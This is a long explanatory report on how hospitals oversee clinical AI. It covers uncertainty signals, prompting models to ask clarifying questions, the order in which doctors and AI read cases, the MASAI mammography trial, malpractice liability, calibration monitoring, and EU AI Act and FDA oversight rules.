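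An uncertainty signal that misses errors can also do harm by making a doctor less careful. Suppose she catches 45 of every 100 AI errors without a signal. With one, she catches 70% of the errors it flags but only 20% of those it doesn't. If it flags 80 of the 100 errors, she catches 56 of those and 4 of the others, for a total of 60. If the models share most of the errors and the signal flags only 30, she catches 21 and 14, for a total of 35, fewer than she would catch without it. In this example, the signal has to flag more than half of the errors to help. The calculation leaves out false warnings, which could lead her to reject good advice.

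Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive that clinicians who use AI to check AI will be "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". The nudge trial suggests this is too pessimistic for planted errors, but it doesn't test his concern about errors that models make on their own and may share with each other.

### Asking for missing information

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis usually asks another question or orders a test, but language models tend to settle on an answer too early. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Marc Succi and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases and found them much better at making the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open.

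*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026) presents BODHI, a set of instructions meant to change this behaviour without retraining the model. In a first pass, the model estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any warning signs. In a second pass, it writes the reply that the clinician sees. Depending on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case, this reply ranges from going ahead with monitoring to referring the case to a human expert.

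The researchers tested two small and now dated models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions. The quality scores below come from The Brighter Side.

| | GPT-4.1-mini, before | GPT-4.1-mini, with BODHI | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, with BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with an appropriate clarifying question | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
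| Overall quality score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

The large rise in questions is not very surprising, since the instructions require the model to write some. It also doesn't show that the model can detect when a question is needed. If 97% of replies contain a question, seeing one gives a doctor almost no information about whether this case is more doubtful than the last. The improvement in quality is better evidence, at least for GPT-4.1-mini, though communication scores fell by about 12 points in both models.

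The reported effect sizes also need careful interpretation. Cohen's d divides a difference by the standard deviation, and a value of 0.8 usually counts as large. For GPT-4.1-mini's quality score, d was 11.56, which implies a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. That probably reflects how little the average score changed between five runs on the same cases. A d this large shows that the difference is repeatable, but not that it matters to patients.

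BODHI also relies on the model to estimate its own confidence, which language models do poorly. A model that is confidently wrong about a simple-looking emergency would still answer. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier, conceptual version that sorts cases by complexity and by how much harm a mistake could do. This version refers life-threatening cases to a person even when they look straightforward. That seems safer, although the model would still have to recognize that the case was life-threatening.

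Researchers disagree about how much instructions alone can make language models humbler. *CLEAR* (2026) tested medical question answering and concluded that models' lack of humility is an inherent bias that better prompts can't easily remove. Its questions were multiple-choice, so it didn't test whether a model would ask for more information. Outside medicine, *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) added a short instruction about humility and found that GPT-5 escalated 28 percentage points more often on a web research test, but its accuracy fell by 6 points.

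There is no evidence yet that BODHI helps clinicians make better decisions. In March 2026, MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* reported that the team was working to introduce it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health. In July, Lange said researchers had tested it only on written cases.

Other AI assistants have had mixed results when used by doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The experiment tested the assistant as a whole, so it can't show what a signal of doubt or a request for information would add.

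*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognize and explain diagnostic uncertainty, on 200 cases. Experts who used it did 10.7% better at recognizing uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate. The model's output conflicted with 28 of the 38 diagnoses that the experts initially got wrong and with only 14 of the 162 they got right. A conflict was therefore a good reason to recheck the case, but the experts seem to have corrected few of their mistakes.

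## Where to place human review in the clinical workflow

An uncertainty signal can show a doctor which AI answers to check, but a hospital still has to decide when she sees an answer and whether she must form her own opinion first. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees what, and when | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | The doctor sees the case and the AI's answer together | Her own oversights and obvious AI errors | Plausible AI errors | Usually one look at each case |
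| Doctor's judgment first | She records an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise hers | AI errors that contradict her opinion, and some oversights | Her own errors, if she won't revise them | A second look, mainly where the two disagree |
| AI as second reader | Doctor and AI judge separately, and a person settles disagreements | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors that both make | Extra work for each disagreement, but a saving if the AI replaces a human reader |
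| AI sorts cases by risk | The AI scores every case, and high scores get more readers | Oversights in high-risk cases | Disease that the AI scores as low-risk and the only reader misses | A large saving if most cases score low |
| AI acts within limits | A clinician sets limits beforehand and checks records afterwards | Actions outside the limits | Wrong actions inside them | Almost none for each action |

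A hospital can combine these arrangements, for example by having AI sort the cases but hiding its marks until the radiologist has examined the images.

### The AI's answer first or the doctor's

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two arrangements. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. Eleven saw the AI's predictions alongside the X-ray. The other eight had to record their answers before seeing the predictions, and could then revise their answers.

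When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The flag, a red triangle, appeared when the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw it from the start reported 20% of findings just below that cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. In the other group the jump was only 15 points, from 25% to 40%. That group rarely revised an answer, so its jump probably reflects differences between the X-rays, which would leave about 13 points of the first group's jump as the effect of the flag.

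Overall accuracy was 91% when the AI's output was shown first and 90% when the radiologist answered first. Neither figure is very informative, because a radiologist who reported no findings at all would have scored 93%. Accuracy on findings on which radiologists usually agree is more useful. When the AI was right about these, accuracy was 96% with the AI first and 94% with the radiologist first. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% with the AI first and 66% with the radiologist first. The formula for assisted accuracy used earlier implies that showing the AI first gives better results if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time. This threshold is rough because the differences are small compared with their margins of error.

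Answering first didn't slow the radiologists down, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept their own view in about 95% of disagreements with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI less useful.

Fogliato and colleagues review experiments with members of the public, which have had mixed results. Requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved their predictions in one experiment, made no difference in another and reduced reliance on wrong advice in a third. Making people request the AI's answer or wait for it to load reduced their reliance on the AI and improved their performance, but they took longer.

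Doctors seem more willing to revise a written diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4 between December 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-seven could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first diagnosed each case themselves, then pasted their answers into the chatbot and received a comparison of their assessment with the AI's.

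Physicians who consulted the AI first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before consulting it and 82% afterward. The three-point difference between the two groups could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference could be chance too. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so having to answer first didn't deter them, although people who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI already.

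GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so a physician who followed it closely would usually have gained. Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors in its answers, so the trial can't show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. Recording physicians' first answers did reveal some harm, since their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12. The same comparison isn't possible for physicians who saw the AI first, because they gave no earlier answer.

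Receiving the physician's diagnoses first can also bias the AI. In one sample, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. This happened despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the software obtain the AI's answer before passing on the physician's.

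### AI as a second reader

A second reader is most useful for finding what the first one missed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. The physicians first said whether they saw one, then looked at the AI's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan. They missed the pneumothorax in 339 readings of the subtle cases, but after the AI's alert they said they would order a scan in 211 of those (62%). On X-rays without a pneumothorax, the share of readings in which they would order a scan rose by only 5.7 percentage points.

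The veterinary radiologists had been far less willing to change their answers, possibly because the physicians could order a scan without admitting that their first answers were wrong. But the AI was right about every X-ray that Cırıl and colleagues used, so a physician who always followed it would have made no mistakes. The experiment shows that a second reader can recover missed cases, but not whether the physicians would have rejected a false alert.

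In a stricter version, the doctor reads without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms this way. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the first readings independent, but automation bias can still affect the conference, where participants know what the AI found.

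How much time AI saves depends on whether it joins the human readers or replaces one of them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested AI in place of one human reader of retinal photographs, with a specialist settling disagreements. It reports that specialists had much less to read and that, in selected settings, diagnostic performance was comparable to that of two human readers.

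In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma, a few highly experienced clinicians described using AI as a second opinion only when they were unsure. This takes little time, and many doctors would find it natural because they already consult colleagues in the same way. But it can't catch mistakes doctors make when they feel sure.

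### Sorting mammograms by risk

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

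The AI, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of their reading. The AI labelled about 1% of examinations as extra-high-risk, and the radiologists were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

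*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
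| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The 44% refers to the number of readings, not the time they took, but AI support needn't make each reading slower. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readings took just under 150 seconds with or without AI.

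The trial's designers wanted to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so they succeeded. But the interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers acknowledging that the study was not statistically powered to show superiority.

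The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because every cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not finding that cancer helps the woman. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring because these are the most likely to be harmless. The trial hasn't shown whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

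Screening programmes elsewhere also had higher detection rates with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the rate in a German study of 463,094 women was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and that the rate in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### The radiologist's part in MASAI

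MASAI compared two whole workflows. With AI, most examinations had one reader instead of two, that reader saw a risk score, the AI's marks appeared at the end, and the strongest flags came with an instruction to recall. The trial shows that this workflow as a whole worked in this Swedish programme. Its AI arm had no group in which the AI decided alone or radiologists read without seeing the score, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed or how many of the 338 cancers a radiologist would have found unaided.

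Radiologists did overrule the AI in one result. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whom the AI labelled extra-high-risk, dismissing about 400 flags. Recalling all of these women would have raised recalls by roughly 36%. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need the final decision to keep false positives low. That is probably right, although the figure alone doesn't show whether any of the women who weren't recalled had cancer.

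The visible risk score was meant to influence the readers, an effect the researchers call "beneficial bias." A low score should discourage unnecessary recalls, and a high one should make the radiologist look harder. But a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has already seen that score. Cancer is rare among low-scoring cases, so the trade-off may well be worthwhile, but it relies on the same tendency to follow the AI that made breast-screening readers overlook cancers it hadn't marked.

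The radiologists' use of the AI may also have changed during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. Together with the final totals, this implies rates of about 7 and 4.5 among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing the results of the women they recalled. Chance could also explain the change in rates.

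### Acting within limits

Nobody can approve each decision of a system that acts every few minutes. An automated insulin pump, for example, adjusts the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. The patient and the clinician choose settings such as the glucose target in advance and review the records at later appointments. The settings can prevent an extreme dose, but a faulty sensor reading can still lead to a wrong dose that the settings allow.

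Small permitted errors can also add up. Suppose software may change a drug dose by up to 10% a day without a clinician's approval. If it wrongly raises the dose by 8% every day for a week, each change is within the limit, but the final dose is 71% too high (1.08^7 ≈ 1.71). The clinician also has to limit the total change and decide how far the dose may move before the software must alert her. Tighter limits catch more errors but interrupt her more often.

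### How liability discourages disagreement

A doctor who overrules an AI may have to defend that decision in court. A March 2026 study in *Nature Health* tested how jurors might react to the order of reading. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. A radiologist had to check a CT scan for bleeding in the brain before another doctor gave a clot-dissolving drug. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The drug then made the bleeding worse, causing irreversible brain damage.

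In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and 74 of 140 (53%) found a breach. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions, so the participants were responding to whether the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI.

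An earlier study by the same group used the same case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but only a third did among participants who were told how often the AI's negative results are wrong.

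These results give a radiologist a reason to follow a flag she doubts. If she overrules it correctly, she gains little, but if she is wrong, the flag becomes evidence against her. By the rule for decision thresholds, if missing a bleed is 19 times as bad as ordering an unneeded test, testing makes sense at a risk of 5% or more (1 / (1 + 19)). If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem twice as bad to her, she will order the test at a risk of 2.6% or more (1 / (1 + 38)). Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients are harmed through anxiety and further tests. If radiologists in MASAI had been afraid to dismiss the AI's strongest flags, they could have recalled hundreds more women.

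Real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, whereas these participants read a short description online. AJMC adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. The experiment also did not measure whether reading twice makes patients safer. The researchers think it should in theory reduce automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. But a hospital that adopts it only for legal protection may get a hurried first reading that protects only the radiologist.

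### What a reviewer needs

Clinicians are more likely to review AI output well if they can see the evidence. A radiologist has the original images, but a doctor who checks an AI-written summary without the patient's record can't tell what the summary omits. AHRQ notes that people retain information better when they produce it themselves, so she may also remember less about the patient. If she records her own opinion first, she can compare it with the AI's answer, though the veterinary radiologists show that she must also be willing to reconsider her opinion.

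A reviewer also needs enough time. A doctor who must approve 100 AI-written messages an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, including those that require her to open the patient's record. Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but if they fill all the saved time with more cases, the doctor may have none left for the doubtful ones.

The reviewing doctor needs the authority to overrule the AI, and she should not have to justify every disagreement if she never has to justify agreeing. The MASAI radiologists had that authority and overruled most of the AI's strongest flags. The mock-jury studies suggest that a formal right to disagree may not be enough if doctors expect a court to punish them for using it. Telling jurors the AI's error rates could help, which is possible only if the hospital has measured them.

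Finally, the radiologist needs to learn what happened to her patients, including those she cleared. The physicians whom Vinas and colleagues tested had too few untreated patients for comparison, and screening has a similar gap. Radiologists soon hear whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but a cancer they missed may not appear for two years, and another hospital may diagnose it. Someone has to trace those missed cancers through a cancer registry and send them back to the radiologist with her original reading and the AI's score. Without these cases, she learns how often she and the AI raise false alarms but nothing about the cancers they both missed.

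## Local testing, monitoring and legal duties of oversight

A doctor cannot tell from a single patient's outcome that a risk model's estimate of 10% was wrong, but her hospital can compare thousands of outcomes with the model's estimates and switch the model off if it has become less accurate. European law will require hospitals to do some of this from 2028. American rules put more of the responsibility on manufacturers and, for some software, on the doctor.

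### Testing a model before anyone acts on it

The first step is to run the model on the hospital's own past records, because patients, measurements and definitions differ between hospitals. The precision of this test depends mainly on how many patients were sick. If 20 of 1,000 patients were sick and the model flags 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If 100 were sick and the model flags 80 of them, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

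Testing a model on past records can also make it look better than it is. Suppose a nurse took a blood sample at 9 a.m. and the laboratory reported the result at noon. If the record shows only the 9 a.m. time, the evaluation lets the model use the result three hours before any doctor could have seen it.

A silent trial avoids this problem. The model runs on live data alongside normal care, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output, so it can't influence treatment. Dutta's team tested Epic's revised sepsis model this way. But a silent trial can't show how staff would respond to alerts. The hospital also has to decide beforehand whether anyone will step in if the hidden output suggests a patient is in danger.

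The trial also shows how many alerts each decision threshold would produce. Suppose a threshold of 5% best balances harms and benefits but would produce 30 alerts a day, and nurses have time to check only 15. The hospital can assign more nurses, or raise the threshold and accept missing more sick patients. Otherwise, the nurses will have to skip half the alerts or check them all hastily.

### A thousand patients at 10%

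Once the model is in use, the hospital can check its calibration by counting events. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a stated risk of 10%. About 100 should have the event, but chance will move the count up or down. For n patients with the same risk p, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of that movement, is:

Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

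| Patients | Expected events | Standard deviation | Observed events | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 108 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 140 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 1.3 |

With a well-calibrated model, chance alone would produce 108 or more events about one time in five, so 108 is no reason for concern. Chance would produce at least 140 less than once in 10,000 times, so the hospital should investigate if it sees 140. The last row has the same 40% excess as the second, but with only 100 patients, chance could easily explain it.

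Real patients have different risks, so staff add up the individual estimates to find the expected number of events. To find the standard deviation, they add up p × (1 − p) for every patient, where p is that patient's estimated risk, and take the square root. The calculation assumes that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's, which would be wrong during an outbreak of infection.

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If a hospital checks a new group of patients every month and investigates any count more than two standard deviations from the expected number, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 43% chance of triggering at least one investigation in a year. A limit of three standard deviations reduces this to about 3%, but real problems take longer to detect. For patients at 10% risk, a 40% excess of events typically takes about 500 patients to reach the stricter limit.

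Staff should run the same check on subgroups, because errors in different subgroups can cancel out in the total. If 70 of the 100 events occurred among 500 older patients and 30 among 500 younger ones, both counts would be three standard deviations (of 6.7 events each) from the expected count of about 50.

A count of 140 doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The hospital may have started recording the event more thoroughly, or its care may have got worse, and replacing the model wouldn't fix that.

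### Late outcomes and successful treatment

For many models, the outcomes arrive too late for a quick check. If the 10% is a one-year risk, the hospital can't compare the six-month count with 100. It has to compare it with the number of events expected by then, which is 50 only if events occur evenly through the year. For a ten-year risk of heart disease, a full check takes a decade, by which time the hospital may have replaced the model.

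Some outcomes never reach the hospital's records. If 140 patients have the event but 28 of them go to another hospital, the first hospital counts 112. That is only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number, so a serious error looks like chance. Linking records to a national registry can help. Meanwhile, staff can watch for changes in the average risk estimate or the share of missing test results. These figures are available immediately, but a change in them shows only that the data have changed. The model may still be accurate.

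Treatment can make a correct model seem to overestimate the risk, as with the blood pressure warnings, but it can also hide a real error. Suppose the patients' risk without extra treatment has risen to 14%, but doctors who see the model's estimates treat more patients and prevent 30% of the events. The hospital counts 98 events and concludes that the model is well calibrated, although the model underestimates the risk patients would face without the extra treatment.

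Outcomes from the silent trial are a useful comparison because the model had not yet influenced anyone's treatment. They become less useful as patients and treatments change. The hospital can also record which patients received extra treatment, but those who didn't may have been healthier to begin with. Withholding the model's output for a random sample of patients would give a fairer comparison, if an ethics committee accepted it.

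### Overrides, incidents and withdrawal

Hospitals can also track how often doctors overrule a model, but this rate doesn't show whether the doctors were right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases at each of two hospitals, and doctors at each overrule it 70 times. At the first, they correct 40 of its errors and overrule 30 correct answers. At the second, they correct only 5 errors and overrule 65 correct answers. Both hospitals have an override rate of 7%, but final accuracy is 96% at the first and 89% at the second. Hospitals have to compare doctors' decisions with confirmed diagnoses to detect this difference. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have improved or doctors may have stopped checking it.

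An incident investigation starts from one patient, such as someone who died after the model estimated her risk at 2%, and may uncover a fault that affects many others. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in different units, so that a normal result changes from 1 to 88. A model built for the old units would classify healthy kidneys as failing. Once investigators discover this in one patient, they can find everyone else whose estimate used the new units, if they have a record of the model's version, the data it received, its output and what the doctor did.

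The remedy depends on the fault. Staff can correct wrong units, and recalibration may be enough if the model still ranks patients well but overstates every risk. A model that no longer ranks them well needs to be retrained or replaced, and the hospital should run the new version silently before switching. The hospital should also decide in advance under what conditions it would withdraw the model, and make sure staff can work without it.

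### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, its overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation and stop it safely.

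Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety even when staff follow those instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

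The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not appear for two years.

A hospital can also become a provider itself. Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* page reproduces from the official text, treats anyone as a provider if they substantially modify a high-risk system or make a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. A hospital might do the latter by adapting an ordinary chatbot for diagnosis. In either case, the hospital would need a quality management system and a formal assessment of the product. The original developer would have to tell the hospital about known limitations and failures, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

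### Which date applies to medical devices

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Those laws include the European regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, so the later date applies to AI-enabled devices that count as high-risk.

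Annex III also covers systems for triaging emergency patients, so a medical device used for emergency triage could fall under both annexes. Under the Omnibus, the provider of such a device should follow the assessment procedure in the device rules, but the article that sets the dates doesn't mention such overlaps.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers further copies of the same model, so a company can keep selling an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption could discourage a company from redesigning a model that has become less accurate, since the redesigned model would have to meet the full requirements.

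The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime but left medical devices in it. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, objected that companies would face parallel obligations and wanted all the AI requirements applied through device law. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the European Parliament had proposed moving devices too, but this was rejected in the final compromise. The Omnibus's response to the objection about duplication is that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI and lets companies build its checks into their existing procedures.

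The European Parliament and Council also required the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that certain requirements of the Act can be limited. The Commission may limit the requirements in Article 14, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

The Omnibus didn't amend the device regulations, which already require manufacturers to report serious incidents. On 16 December 2025, the Commission had separately proposed simplifying those regulations. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warned that this proposal might end the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices.

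### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress excluded some decision support software from that category in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its current guidance on where the boundary lies. A transcript of the version dated 29 January, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists four conditions that software must meet to fall outside device regulation:

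1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates decision support software as a device unless it meets all four conditions for exemption. An AI tool that reads mammograms or heart tracings is therefore a device, no matter how well it explains its results.

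The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, and on which patients. The software should also point out facts that matter for each patient, such as missing or unexpected data. A doctor could then see, for instance, that the developers had tested the software on few people over 80, or that it had no recent blood test for the patient.

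The FDA does not think doctors can be relied on to review software's output properly when a decision is urgent, because they are unlikely to have time and are more prone to automation bias. In its examples, software that uses a few standard measurements to predict future heart attacks or strokes can be exempt from device requirements, but not if it predicts one within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert would probably also be too urgent.

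Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the FDA for not making clear when a decision counts as time-critical. National Law Review points out that the term could cover many healthcare situations. The 24-hour example helps but doesn't settle whether a decision due in three days is time-critical.

Under the guidance, software that gives a specific instruction instead of options normally fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad options just to produce a list. The FDA expects the doctor to review and finalize a single diagnosis, but checking it may be harder when the software shows no alternatives.

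The four conditions cover only software for professionals. The FDA considers software a device if it gives such recommendations to patients, though separate policies determine whether the agency enforces device requirements. Covington regards the lack of detail on consumer tools as a gap, which matters because millions of people ask chatbots about their health.

Whether a program counts as a medical device also affects incident reporting. American hospitals must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury. If a program is not a device, these rules don't apply to it, and a hospital may be the only institution that ever learns of its errors.

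### Planned updates

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement could delay useful corrections to AI devices. Since 2022, American law has therefore allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan for future changes. The FDA wants the plan to describe each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and the expected benefits and risks.

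A plan might allow a company to retrain a model on new scans every year, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test cases stays above 90% and specificity doesn't fall. If a new version passes, the company could release it without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as using the model for children when the FDA cleared it only for adults, could require one. Even a permitted update may perform badly at a particular hospital, so staff need to know when the version changes and test the new one locally.

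In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. The paper asks for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Seeks Public Input Relating to Regulatory Considerations* (2026). Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that one idea is to assess these devices much as medicine assesses physicians. An examination could test a wide range of skills, but a high average score can hide rare and dangerous errors, as the triage tests of chatbots showed.

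### What the American Medical Association wants

In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and call for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that the AMA also demands transparency and audits, including where insurers use AI to decide what to cover.

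In August, the AMA called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. For mental health chatbots, it wants mandatory safety monitoring and harm reporting, and penalties for systems that pose as licensed clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. These proposals come from a professional body and are not law.

Owens also reports that the AMA's position has been challenged in a *JAMA* opinion article, in which Ezekiel Emanuel and others argued that AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at several tasks, and that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that a diagnostic test alone isn't the practice of medicine, and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Whyte was defending a role for doctors in care, but his argument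 isn't evidence that a diagnosis from a model becomes more accurate when a doctor reviews it. The AMA represents the profession whose role is in dispute, which is a reason to judge its proposals by the evidence for them.

### Is a named overseer enough?

A hospital that assigned oversight to a doctor without the time or authority to overrule the system would have trouble showing that she had the "necessary support" required by Article 26 of the AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* criticizes organizations that treat an organizational chart as sufficient for oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with decision-making authority, rules for when to intervene and escalate, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

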